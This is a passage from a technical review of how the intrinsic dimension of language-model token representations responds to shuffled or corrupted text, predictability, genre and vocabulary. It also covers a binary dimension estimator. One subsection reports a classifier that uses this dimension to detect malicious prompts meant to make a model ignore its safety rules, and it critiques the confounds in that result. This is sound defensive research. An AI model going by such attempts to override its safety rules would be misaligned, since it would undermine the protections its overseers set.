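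The two results are compatible because cosine similarity depends on where the origin is and intrinsic dimension does not. Adding the same vector of length three to two perpendicular unit vectors, in a direction perpendicular to both, raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9 but leaves the distance between their endpoints unchanged. Similarly, adding a common vector to every token moves the cloud without changing its shape. Shuffling may therefore strengthen a component that all tokens share while the differences between tokens spread over more directions.

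This distinction matters for a study that derives dimension from alignment. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm*, define a *correlator* for the tokens of a text at one layer:

E = ⟨tᵢ · tⱼ⟩ / ⟨‖tₖ‖²⟩.

The numerator is the average inner product of two different token vectors, and the denominator is the average squared length of a token vector. E is close to zero when the vectors point in unrelated directions and close to one when they nearly coincide.

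Song and colleagues connect E with dimension by treating a layer as a projection that removes m of the cloud's d dimensions. If the removed directions are random relative to the tokens, each token loses on average m/(d − 1) of its squared length. They also assume that the inner products between different tokens stay the same on average. E then grows by a factor of (d − 1)/(d − 1 − m), so E(d − 1) stays constant from layer to layer. They set the constant by running the text through a copy of the model with random weights, where they assume the tokens fill the entire embedding space.

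In Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, the correlator first fell and then rose towards one. Song and colleagues interpret this as an expansion into a working space of about a hundred dimensions over roughly the first tenth of the layers, followed by a contraction to about ten dimensions. They describe the pattern as "independent of the input sentence structure". Its general shape agrees with the early peak in prompt-level ID.

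The evidence for that independence comes from five passages adapted from Wikipedia, on quantum entanglement, Kafka, CRISPR, dark matter and Marco Polo. The pattern appears in all five despite their differences in subject and style, which suggests that it does not depend on the topic. But all five are coherent English prose, so they cannot show whether the pattern depends on sentence structure. Testing that would require passages without it, such as shuffled ones. Viswanathan and colleagues find an early peak in both ordinary and shuffled prompts, so the rise and fall may well be general, but in their data the height of the peak clearly depends on structure.

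Shuffling would be a severe test of the formula. Song and colleagues report that cosine similarity and the correlator follow the same trend. If shuffling raises the correlator, as it does cosine similarity, then a constant E(d − 1) implies that shuffled prompts have fewer dimensions, whereas the nearest-neighbour estimators find more. At least one of the two methods would then not be measuring the dimension of the token cloud. The correlator is more likely to be the one that fails, because moving the cloud relative to the origin changes E but not the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud.

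### Replacing words instead of moving them

Shuffling destroys word order, so it cannot show whether the ID responds to anything else. In a second experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the word order of Wikipedia articles from WikiText but replaced 10% to 100% of the words with random words unrelated in meaning. They used Llama and three GRIDE range scalings.

The ID averaged over all layers rose with the share of words replaced, and was already clearly higher with 10% replaced than in the intact texts. The increase typically levelled off once 40% to 60% of the words were replaced. The differences between replacement levels were largest in layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the replacements preserve the basic syntactic structure, so the ID must be sensitive to local semantic incoherence, and that its gradual rise reflects degrees of coherence.

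However, keeping the word order preserves the grammar only if each replacement belongs to the same word class as the word it replaces. In "Anna dropped the glass and it broke", replacing "dropped" with "copper" removes the first verb. Viswanathan and colleagues describe the replacements as random and unrelated in meaning but do not mention matching word class.

Unlike shuffling, replacing words with random ones also introduces new vocabulary. Ordinary prose reuses a small set of words, and every copy of a word starts from the same vector. Replacing a hundred of a thousand words swaps many repeated words for words that occur once, which changes the point cloud before the model adds any context. The largest gaps appear several layers in, so the starting vectors probably don't account for the entire effect. But new vocabulary can affect the later layers too, so a rise in intrinsic dimension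 at 10% replacement could reflect a wider range of words as easily as a loss of coherence.

The levelling off may also have a simple explanation. If half of the words are random, only about 3% of five-word stretches remain intact, compared with 59% when a tenth are random. Replacing more than half of the words would therefore have little further effect on a model that depended on short stretches of familiar text. The curve is equally consistent with the loss of local word patterns and with a graded sense of meaning.

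Corruption can raise or lower the dimension, depending on its type. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted WikiText passages in six ways and used TwoNN to measure how the dimension of GPT-2's token clouds changed. Random token substitution produced the largest increase. At higher corruption rates, replacing single characters or adding keyboard typos lowered the estimated dimension in the early layers.

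These changes all disrupt the text for a reader, and they all made it much harder for GPT-2 to predict. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. Replacing 30% of the characters raised average surprisal from 3.92 to 7.21 but lowered the intrinsic dimension (ID) in early layers, so corruption does not always raise the ID.

The likely reason is tokenisation. A misspelled word usually breaks into short fragments from a small set, and these recur often, so the early layers may hold many similar vectors. Chan and colleagues caution that such damage changes how the text divides into tokens. They also cut their inputs to 128 tokens, well below the length at which prompt-level estimates become reliable. Their results are better evidence that the kind of damage matters than of the size of each effect.

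Their surprisal figures also depend heavily on the replacement words. Replacing half the tokens with random entries from GPT-2's vocabulary, which includes word fragments, gave an average surprisal of 10.24. Replacing half the words with random alphabetic tokens gave 8.56, and using dictionary synonyms gave 6.07. Synonyms would be a useful control for the experiment on Llama, because they introduce new words but keep much of the meaning. If random words gave a much higher ID than an equal number of synonyms, the argument from new vocabulary would be much weaker. The comparison would still need to account for the difference in surprisal.

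### The opposite result for last tokens

Shuffling has the opposite effect on last-token ID. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) sampled 20-token sequences from three collections of text and kept only the last token's representation from each sequence, so that every cloud contained 10,000 points. Across five models, the dimension rose to a peak, typically between layers 6 and 20. When they shuffled all the tokens in each collection before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low throughout the layers.

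Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high last-token ID is a sign of linguistic processing. In Pythia, which has public intermediate versions, the ID grew and its peak sharpened during training, and untrained models had no peak. Cheng and colleagues call the high-dimensional layers an *abstraction phase*, in which the model first forms a full abstract representation of its input.

One piece of evidence for this phase is *information imbalance*, a score of how well nearest neighbours in one space predict nearest neighbours in another. For N points in spaces A and B, it is

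Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σᵢ rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the rank in space B of the point that is nearest to point i in space A. If the nearest neighbour in A is also among the nearest in B, the ranks are small and Δ is close to zero. If the neighbours in A are unrelated to those in B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about one. From the ID peak to the first layer, Δ was high. Text sequences that were neighbours at the peak had not been neighbours at the start, so the model had regrouped them by something other than their surface form.

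Cheng and colleagues also trained *probes*, small models that predict labelled properties from representations. Probes for syntactic and semantic properties began to perform fairly well at about the ID peak, as did classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments. Representations from the peak layers of different models could be used to predict one another, and models in which the phase began earlier were better at predicting text. These results don't identify links between the tokens inside a sequence, because no last-token measurement can.

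Corrupting the text therefore lowers the dimension of the last-token cloud but raises that of the token cloud of a single prompt. Differences between the experiments do not easily explain this reversal. Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced the last-token result in Llama with milder damage. They shuffled tokens only within each 20-token excerpt, and the intact excerpts still had the higher peak. These excerpts are far shorter than the 1,024-token prompts, but Cheng and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated their experiments on Pythia and OPT with 128-token sequences.

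Viswanathan and colleagues' explanation is harder to accept. For single prompts, they follow Acevedo and colleagues in holding that shared semantic content lowers the dimension, so shuffling raises it. For last tokens, they write that shuffled texts are "less likely to share semantic content", and that this leads to a lower dimension. Less shared content would then raise the dimension for single prompts but lower it for last tokens, and they don't say why. They reproduced the reversal but did not test their explanation, which they could have done, for instance, by varying how much content the texts share while leaving their word order intact.

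Cheng and colleagues explain the last-token half more simply. A trained model extracts many properties from a coherent text, such as its subject, tone and grammatical state, and the last token carries them forward. Texts can differ in all these properties, so their last tokens vary in many independent ways. The model can extract much less from a shuffled text, so the last tokens vary in fewer ways.

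This account extends to single prompts only if the context shared by a text's tokens restricts how they differ from one another, and neither group tested whether it does. Tokens from one coherent text have the same subject and tone, which may make them alike until the text is shuffled. But a summary of the text added equally to every token would shift the cloud without changing its dimension. Because of the sign reversal, results about abstraction in the last-token cloud cannot serve as evidence that a high or low prompt-level ID reflects meaning.

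### Active concepts in scrambled text

Work with sparse autoencoders gives some independent support to the finding that scrambled prompts occupy more dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each token representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often find that a direction corresponds to a recognisable concept. In *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), Suresh, Joseph and colleagues used ordinary text to train one autoencoder for each layer of a small Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They then cut other texts into short runs of words, shuffled the runs and counted how many directions were active.

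Scrambled text activated more directions than ordinary text. The increase was largest in the middle layers and grew as the runs became shorter. An image model showed the same pattern when the patches of a picture were shuffled. Suresh and colleagues interpret the increase as a model imposing familiar concepts on input that lacks structure. If so, a scrambled prompt might have a higher ID because the model represents many unrelated interpretations of it. The extra dimensions would then contain more semantic content, little of it from the prompt.

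However, the number of active directions and the dimension of a token cloud are different quantities. If every token in a prompt activated the same fifty directions in the same proportions, the count would be fifty but the tokens would lie along a single line. Tokens that each activate only one direction can still form a high-dimensional cloud if the directions differ. The autoencoders were also trained on ordinary text, so they may need more directions to approximate unfamiliar representations. If so, part of the increase would reflect the autoencoders' poor fit rather than a change in what the model computes.

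### Separating word order, syntax, topic and meaning

The manipulations preserve different properties of a text, which makes the comparison between them more informative than any one alone.

| Manipulation | Vocabulary of each text | Word order | Topic | Effect on ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling all tokens of a prompt | Unchanged | Lost | Still recognisable from the words | Prompt-level ID rises |
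| Replacing words at random | Changed | Remaining words keep their places | Fades as more words change | Prompt-level ID rises |
| Shuffling a whole collection before sampling | Changed | Lost | Lost | Last-token ID falls |

Shuffling controls for topic better than for the other properties. A fully shuffled article about dark matter still contains "galaxy", "gravity" and "matter" exactly as often as before, so neither a change of subject nor new vocabulary can explain the rise in ID. The experiment shows that prompt-level ID depends on the order of the tokens and not only on which tokens are present.

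A full shuffle cannot separate the effects of grammar, sentence meaning and the order of events, because it disrupts them all at once. It also breaks the spelling of every word that consists of several tokens, because it moves tokens rather than whole words. Shuffling whole words would avoid this. Replacing each word with an unrelated word of the same class and ending, to produce grammatical nonsense, would come closer to separating syntax from meaning. Changing only the order of sentences would isolate the structure of the wider text.

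None of the manipulations could support the strong reading. Fully shuffling a prompt breaks almost every link between tokens at once, so a higher ID cannot be traced to any one kind of link, such as that between a pronoun and its referent or a verb and its object. Testing that reading would require changing one kind of link while keeping the words, grammar and difficulty of the text nearly constant.

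Neither prompt-level experiment controls for how hard the text is to predict. Shuffled sentences and random replacements are much harder to predict than ordinary prose, and prompt-level ID correlates with average surprisal even across undamaged prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues use this correlation themselves when they compare prompts with last tokens, attributing the lower peak of intact prompts to their lower surprisal.

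## Predictability and kind of text as rival explanations

The shuffling and replacement experiments did not control for predictability. Prompt-level ID might therefore reflect how predictable a text is, or its genre, and change when relations are broken only because breaking them also changes those properties. Comparing intact texts can test this, because they differ widely in surprisal and genre.

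### Surprisal across intact prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues averaged surprisal over the tokens of each of their 2,244 prompts and correlated the result with the logarithm of the prompt's ID at each layer. The correlation was positive in all four models from the early layers onwards, and in Llama it was positive whether ID was estimated with GRIDE, TLE or ESS. For OPT, the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, was 0.69 with TwoNN and 0.73 with a range scaling of 8. Surprisal therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the ID rankings of prompts in OPT.

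Earlier studies of last-token ID found no such consistent relationship. Viswanathan and colleagues list Spearman correlations of 0.51 with ESS and 0.13 with TwoNN for OPT, and −0.46 at a wider neighbourhood scale across several models and text collections. Only the 0.51 is statistically significant. Each data point in those studies is a whole collection of texts, so they have far fewer data points than a study of single prompts. The contrast is weak evidence that ID follows surprisal more closely across single prompts than across collections.

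Meaning may still play a role if ID correlates with surprisal, because relations between words are one reason why text is predictable. Someone who has read that Anna dropped a glass, for example, can guess that it broke. But the Pile also contains licence notices, tables and computer code, which are predictable mostly because they repeat fixed patterns. If such texts have low surprisal and low ID, while essays have high values of both, the pooled prompts will show a strong correlation even if there is none among the essays or among the code files.

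### From geometry to entropy

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation through the model's final step. The model multiplies each last-layer token representation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u).

The entropy of the prediction, H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v, is the average surprisal of the next token if it is drawn from the model's predicted probabilities.

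The proposed chain runs from the last layer to the logits, then to entropy, and then to surprisal. The log ID of the last layer and the log ID of the logits have a correlation of 0.98, as expected, since a linear map connects the two clouds. Average entropy and average surprisal are approximately equal over a long prompt when the model's probabilities match the text, as they roughly do for ordinary writing. On scrambled text, a model can assign high probability to the wrong tokens, which makes surprisal higher than entropy. The weakest link is between the ID of the logits and entropy, where the correlation in Llama is 0.6, leaving almost two thirds of the variance in entropy unexplained.

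The chain also covers only the last layer. Viswanathan and colleagues connect it to earlier layers by noting that the ID of the internal layers correlates with the ID of the last layer at more than 0.6. But correlations are not always transitive. If A and B correlate at 0.6 and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.28 to 1. The chain therefore does not explain the measured correlation between early-layer ID and surprisal.

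To explain why dimension and entropy should be related at all, Viswanathan and colleagues work out a toy case. If there are only three possible next tokens, their probabilities add up to one, so every possible prediction is a point in a triangle, which has two dimensions. With m possible tokens the predictions fill a simplex of D = m − 1 dimensions. Suppose that the predictions are spread uniformly over this simplex. The probability p of any one token then has the density (m − 1)(1 − p)^(m − 2). All m tokens contribute equally to the expected entropy, so

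E[H] = m(m − 1) ∫₀¹ (−p log p)(1 − p)^(m − 2) dp = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

With m = D + 1, the sum ends at 1/(D + 1), and for large D it is close to log D − 0.42. Viswanathan and colleagues write D for the number of tokens, which makes little difference when D is large. The expected entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 = 2.02 in ten dimensions and 2.65 in twenty. Doubling the dimension from ten to twenty adds 0.63, and the increase from doubling approaches log 2, or 0.69, as the dimension grows.

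The toy case guarantees the result, because each added dimension also adds a token to choose from. A real model has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, while the ID of a token cloud is around ten. Its predictions occupy a low-dimensional surface inside a simplex of far higher dimension, and their entropy depends mainly on where that surface lies. For example, if the eleven tokens of the ten-dimensional case are joined by a twelfth that always has a probability of 99%, and the eleven share the remaining 1% in the same proportions as before, the predictions still fill ten dimensions, but their expected entropy drops from 2.02 to 0.08. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the relation might not hold for a general surface.

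Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, argue more generally that no fixed law can connect ID and entropy. Multiplying all last-layer vectors by the same positive number leaves their ID unchanged but also multiplies the logits. A small factor makes all tokens almost equally likely, and a large one puts almost all the probability on one token, so the same ID can occur with nearly any entropy. This argument rules out a mathematical law but not an empirical correlation, since training may produce only some of the possible arrangements of vectors.

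Researchers can test the softmax explanation at intermediate layers, because they can read predictions from those layers too. The *tuned lens* is a set of learned maps, one per layer, that convert an intermediate token representation into an estimate of the model's final prediction. Viswanathan and colleagues used it to compute the average entropy of these intermediate predictions for each prompt. The correlation between entropy and log ID was above 0.5 from the early layers onwards in GPT-2 models, and from the middle layers onwards in Pythia models. In Llama and OPT it was not positive until the late layers, and near layer 20 of Llama it was about −0.5.

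Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain the negative value. It is a problem for the softmax explanation, because the tuned lens applies the same final step to layer 20 that the model applies to the last layer, and the lens's learned map should largely preserve the dimension. In Llama, prompts with a higher ID at layer 20 have higher final surprisal but lower entropy in their intermediate predictions. Some other property of the prompts must therefore connect the middle layers with the final surprisal.

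### Human and machine writing

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) had earlier used the ID of a single text's tokens to detect machine-written text, in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*. They passed texts of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa-base, a model in which every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it, and estimated the persistent-homology dimension of each token cloud. Human texts averaged around 9 in several alphabetic languages and around 7 in Chinese, for which they used a multilingual model. Machine-written texts averaged about 1.5 less in each language.

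The average dimension of human texts in English was 9.49 for Wikipedia articles, 9.21 for Reddit fiction and 9.59 for Stack Exchange answers. The standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.3, so a gap of 1.5 clearly separates the averages, but the distributions still overlap. Tulchinskii and colleagues proposed that the dimension of human writing is invariant across subjects and levels of proficiency. Pedashenko and colleagues summarise later detection work, in which the gap between human and machine texts narrowed with newer generators. Researchers also used local changes in dimension to find where a text switches from a human author to a machine.

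Fluent machine text has pronouns with referents and verbs with objects, just as human text does, so missing relations are unlikely to explain its lower dimension. Predictability is a more plausible cause, because a language model writes by choosing tokens it gives a high probability. In a relevant experiment, Pedashenko and colleagues generated texts from 1,000 prompts with two versions of Qwen3 8B, varying the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. They then measured the texts' dimension with Gemma 2 2B.

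The dimension rose with temperature in both versions. In the base version, which had no training to follow instructions, it rose rapidly between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 and then levelled off. In the instruction-trained version, it rose slowly and almost linearly. At low temperatures, the base version often repeated the same sentence many times, which the other version rarely did, so repetition probably explains much of the steep rise. The slower rise could reflect less predictable text, but higher temperatures also widen the vocabulary, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

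### Genre and repeated words

Pedashenko and colleagues found much larger differences between genres than Tulchinskii and colleagues had. They took human and machine texts of at least 150 tokens from a collection made for a detection competition, and used mostly the human ones to study what determines a text's dimension. The average dimension was 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical texts, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, forum posts and fiction. The genres ranked in nearly the same order in Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and RoBERTa. Fiction had the highest dimension of all public sources, but the lowest of the three kinds of text that Tulchinskii and colleagues compared.

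Coherence does not easily explain this ranking, because a published short story is no less coherent than a medical abstract and probably has more links between pronouns and characters. Vocabulary is a better explanation. In Gemma, dimension had a correlation of 0.49 with the variety of function words such as "the" and "of", 0.45 with the variety of two-word sequences, and −0.40 with the overlap of content words between neighbouring sentences. Measures of syntactic variety were only weakly related to dimension in well-formed text.

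The overlap result gives some support to the weak reading, since repeating a content word is one way for a text to stay on its subject. But the variety of function words has an even stronger correlation, and reusing "the" is little evidence that a text stays on its subject. Pedashenko and colleagues also found that tokens whose nearest neighbour was another copy of the same token were on average closer to that neighbour than other tokens were to theirs. So copies of a word stay close together even after the model has added context, and a text that repeats many words forms a cloud with many tight groups.

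Comparing simpler and harder versions of the same text keeps the content roughly constant. Pedashenko and colleagues measured 189 texts that each exist in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. The average dimension was 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones, a difference as large as that between the lowest and highest genre averages. The elementary versions use fewer different words and repeat them more often, which fits the explanation from vocabulary.

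Factors other than repetition also affect the dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues replaced a fifth of the letters in human texts with lookalike characters, changing every copy of a word in the same way to preserve the pattern of repeated words. The dimension barely changed in Gemma, from 8.69 to 8.90, but fell from 9.11 to 6.54 in RoBERTa. They also scrambled the inner letters of each word, again changing all copies alike. The dimension rose to 11.17 in Gemma and rose from 8.11 to 10.25 in Qwen, but stayed almost constant in RoBERTa. They conclude that the dimension is robust to changes that destroy meaning but preserve repetition, but the increases in Gemma and Qwen contradict that conclusion.

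To relate dimension to style, Pedashenko and colleagues used directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from Gemma. Directions associated with academic writing correlated negatively with dimension (−0.30 to −0.43), and those associated with personal or narrative writing correlated positively (0.33 to 0.40). A linear model that combined such directions with measures of vocabulary predicted the dimension of unseen texts with a correlation of 0.68, and its two most important inputs were measures of vocabulary. They also amplified individual directions while Gemma was writing and describe the effects on dimension as causal. However, the results they tabulate for this experiment are changes in style, such as a more formal tone, not changes in measured dimension. These results are good evidence of what the directions represent but do not establish that style determines dimension.

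Pedashenko and colleagues' result on surprisal conflicts with the one from the Pile. They found that dimension correlated clearly with the model's loss on a text, but only weakly after they divided the loss by the number of tokens. They conclude that dimension and predictability are essentially unrelated once length is held constant, except at very low dimensions. This conclusion holds only if the undivided loss is a total over the text, because dividing an average by the length again would mostly measure length.

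Prompt length cannot explain why the two studies disagree, since Viswanathan and colleagues averaged over tokens and used prompts of equal length. The estimators differ, and texts as short as 150 tokens give noisier estimates, which weakens any correlation. The difference in texts may matter more. Viswanathan and colleagues used the Pile, which includes code and boilerplate. Pedashenko and colleagues studied mostly prose and found the remaining dependence at very low dimensions, where repetitive texts lie. The findings could both be correct if a minority of highly repetitive prompts produces much of the correlation in the Pile. Applying both analyses to the same texts would test this.

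### The dimension of a text's predictions

Instead of measuring the token representations, one can measure the predictions that a model makes at successive positions in a text. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, so a text again becomes a cloud with one point per position. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, estimated the *correlation dimension* of such clouds. If S(ε) is the share of all pairs of points that lie within a distance ε of each other, the correlation dimension is the exponent d in

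S(ε) ∝ εᵈ for small ε.

Two points are close when the model predicts nearly the same continuations at their positions. Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured the distance between two predictions p and q as 2 arccos Σ_v √(p_v q_v), which is zero when the predictions are identical and largest when they have no token in common.

With GPT-2 XL, the correlation dimension averaged 6.39 for books in English, 6.81 in Chinese, 7.30 in Japanese and 5.84 in German. Values for English texts of different genres were mostly around 6 and varied most among academic papers, which contain formulas and other irregular notation. English books with their words shuffled averaged 13.0. The correlation dimension thus rises when word order is lost, as prompt-level ID does, but it varies less with genre than prompt-level ID.

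These values exclude every position where one token had a probability of at least 50%. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii included those positions for *Don Quixote*, the estimate at small distances fell from 6.42 to below 2. Confident predictions evidently lie close together, so the share of easily predictable positions can greatly affect a text's dimension.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, replaced the probabilities with their logarithms and used ordinary distances. A list of log-probabilities equals the list of logits minus a single number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The resulting cloud is therefore closely related to the last-layer token cloud, which makes the results relevant to prompt-level ID.

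They applied the measure to the 60 longest articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With Qwen2.5 32B, the dimension ranged from 3.28 to 8.33 and the perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal, from 3.1 to 15.9. The correlation between dimension and perplexity was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.25, so a correlation like the 0.7 in the Pile is very unlikely within this genre. This result calls for some caution because the correlation dimension uses only the closest pairs of points and doesn't correct for crowded regions. Even so, it is what one would expect if the correlation in the Pile came largely from differences between kinds of text.

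Dimension and surprisal also respond differently to the amount of context. Du and Tanaka-Ishii limited how many earlier tokens a model could use for each prediction. As the limit increased, the text became steadily easier to predict, but the dimension rose from about 3 to about 8 at 32 tokens and then fell to around 6.5. The same dimension can therefore occur at very different levels of surprisal, even for the same texts and model.

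The relation is not fixed in deliberately defective texts either. Du and Tanaka-Ishii asked GPT-4o to answer twenty general questions normally and also in repetitive, incoherent and bland ways, then measured the answers with Falcon3 10B.

| Answers | Mean correlation dimension | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

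Repetitive and bland answers are more predictable than normal ones and have a lower dimension, as the predictability account requires. The incoherent answers are less predictable than normal ones but also have a lower dimension, which is a problem for both the predictability account and the claim that broken relations raise the dimension. However, a model imitating incoherence may write well-formed phrases that do not belong together, while random shuffling also destroys local word order. That loss of order may raise the dimension of shuffled books.

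Evidence from Japanese limits how much vocabulary can explain. Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured the correlation dimension of ten novels in their normal script and again in a purely phonetic script with a vocabulary about ten times smaller. A measure of repeated two-token sequences rose from 0.60 to 0.78, but the average dimension barely changed, from 6.44 to 6.57. The correlation dimension of a long text therefore does not simply follow the number of repeated symbols. It is unclear whether the ID of a short text's token cloud would be as stable, because repeated words directly affect the token representations.

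### Detecting malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues also used prompt-level ID to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. They computed each prompt's ID at every layer of Llama and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on these values. On three datasets with prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90, where guessing would give 0.50. On the second dataset, accuracy fell to between 0.59 and 0.68 for prompts of 100 to 500 tokens.

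Such a classifier can succeed without any information about relations between tokens. In the dataset where accuracy was 0.90, the malicious prompts came from a collection of attacks and the benign ones from the Pile. Attack prompts are mostly instructions, while the Pile contains articles, code and web pages, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the kind of text. A classifier using tuned-lens entropy at each layer reached 0.98 on the same dataset, which shows that predictability alone was enough to separate the two groups. A stricter test would compare malicious instructions with harmless ones of similar length and style.

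### Holding surprisal constant

Comparing texts with equal surprisal could help separate coherence from predictability. Shuffling a simple news story in blocks of 16 tokens might make it as hard to predict as an intact philosophy article. If lightly shuffled texts still had a higher ID than intact texts with the same surprisal, predictability could not be the whole explanation. The comparison would need many texts from each genre, since the news story and the article also differ in vocabulary. The texts should also have similar distributions of surprisal across tokens, because a few very surprising tokens and many mildly surprising ones can give the same average but probably different clouds.

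A partial correlation does something similar with statistics. It estimates how strongly two quantities vary together when a third stays constant. If C is the degree to which a text has been disrupted and S is its average surprisal, then

r(ID, C | S) = [r(ID, C) − r(ID, S) r(C, S)] / √[(1 − r(ID, S)²)(1 − r(C, S)²)].

Suppose that ID has a correlation of 0.6 with disruption and 0.7 with surprisal. If disruption and surprisal correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation between disruption and ID, controlling for surprisal, is only 0.09, so disruption adds almost no information about ID beyond what surprisal provides. If they correlate at 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.40, and most of the relation between disruption and ID remains. The raw effect of disruption on ID is the same in both cases, so we cannot use the shuffling experiments to distinguish them without this calculation.

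Coherence makes text easier to predict, so holding surprisal constant removes part of the effect of coherence itself. A partial correlation near zero would therefore mean that ID adds nothing to surprisal as evidence of coherence, but coherence could still affect ID. A clearly positive value would be more informative, provided that genre and vocabulary were also held constant.

Neither Viswanathan and colleagues nor Pedashenko and colleagues report a comparison of intact and disrupted texts at equal surprisal, or a partial correlation of this kind. The encyclopedia articles come closest to holding genre constant, but they are all intact, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of disruption at a given level of surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues already have the ID and surprisal of every prompt, and the Pile labels each text with its source, so they could check whether the correlation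 holds within each source without running a model again.

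## Passages joined from two sources

Shuffling and random replacement damage the text itself, which makes a loss of meaning hard to tell from a loss of predictability. Joining a stretch of one text to a stretch of another does much less damage, because both stretches remain grammatical and almost as predictable as before, and only the connection between them is missing. Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio used such texts to test whether intrinsic dimension (ID) responds to dependence between the parts of a text. They measured passage-level ID, where each point is a whole passage.

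### Adding the dimensions of two halves

The test relies on additivity. If two halves A and B are independent, their dimensions add:

ID(A, B) = ID(A) + ID(B).

Any shortfall from this sum measures their dependence.

Suppose each passage records four coin-toss results, two in each half. If all four come from separate tosses, each half has a dimension of two and the whole has a dimension of four. If the second half repeats one result from the first, so that (a, b) is followed by (b, c), each half still has a dimension of two, but three tosses determine the whole passage. Its dimension is therefore three, a shortfall of one. If the second half repeats both results, the shortfall is two, the largest possible.

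The shortfall does not show what the halves share, and sometimes no pair of items accounts for it. For example, if two bits record coin tosses a and b, and a third records whether the tosses differ, any two of the bits are independent. But any two also determine the third, so the three bits have a dimension of two.

One half can also come from an image. Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2025) used intrinsic dimension to measure correlation between paired representations of images and text, and found clear correlations where existing methods struggled to detect any similarity.

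A count of free coordinates is exactly additive, but an estimate of dimension may not be. In *The dimensionality of the Hopfield model*, Erazo, Acevedo and Ingrosso (2026) call additivity a "heuristic principle" for the estimator that Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio introduced.

### The binary intrinsic dimension

Pythia-410m, the main language model in the text experiment, represents each token with 1,024 numbers, so a passage of 300 tokens is a point with 307,200 coordinates. Nearest-neighbour estimators such as GRIDE greatly underestimate high dimensions, so Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio developed the *binary intrinsic dimension* (BID).

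The method first reduces every number to its sign, which turns a passage into a string of N bits. The distance r between two passages is the number of positions at which their bits differ, known as the Hamming distance. If all the bits were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, r would follow the binomial distribution

P₀(r) = 2⁻ᴺ C(N, r),

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of N. For four bits, the probabilities of distances 0 to 4 are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16.

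Dependence between the bits changes this distribution. To describe the change, the method replaces N with a dimension d(r) that can vary with distance:

P(r) = (1/Z) 2^(−d(r)) C(d(r), r), where d(r) = d₀ + d₁r.

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A program then finds the values of d₀ and d₁ that bring the model closest to the observed distribution P_obs. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

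Σᵣ P_obs(r) log[P_obs(r) / P(r)],

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The BID is d₀, the value of the fitted line at distance zero.

Around 7,500 passages give 28 million distances, all of which can help determine just two parameters. The method doesn't require any two passages to be close together, so it works better in high dimensions than nearest-neighbour methods do. A straight line does not always fit the whole range of distances, so Erazo and colleagues usually fit it only from the smallest distances up to a cutoff.

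Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio checked the estimator on artificial data made of independent blocks of bits. The BID was 8,047 for 10⁴ bits, 80,497 for 10⁵ and 804,624 for 10⁶. Each tenfold increase in bits multiplied the dimension by almost exactly ten, as it should if the dimension is additive.

They also tested the BID on the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Near the model's critical temperature, where correlations extend across the whole grid, the BID grew more slowly than the number of magnets.

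Erazo and colleagues found a similar result for the Hopfield network, a model of memory built from binary units. At high temperatures the units are almost independent, and the BID per unit stayed close to one as the network grew. In a disordered phase at lower temperatures, where correlations involve the whole network, the BID per unit fell as the network grew.

When the network had settled into a stored pattern, the BID per unit was close to zero but did not change with the network's size, because the units fluctuated around the pattern almost independently. The evidence that a system's parts depend on each other is therefore a BID per unit that falls as the system grows, rather than one that is merely low.

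### What the binary dimension depends on

Erazo and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the BID. They define the overlap of two bit strings as x = 1 − 2r/N, which is one for identical strings and averages zero for unrelated ones. If the distances follow a bell curve, then

BID ≈ √N (1 − x̄)^(3/2) / s,

where x̄ is the average overlap over all pairs of strings and s is its standard deviation. They tested this on the Hopfield network, but the derivation uses only the fitted distribution, so the formula should also apply to text wherever the bell curve is a good approximation.

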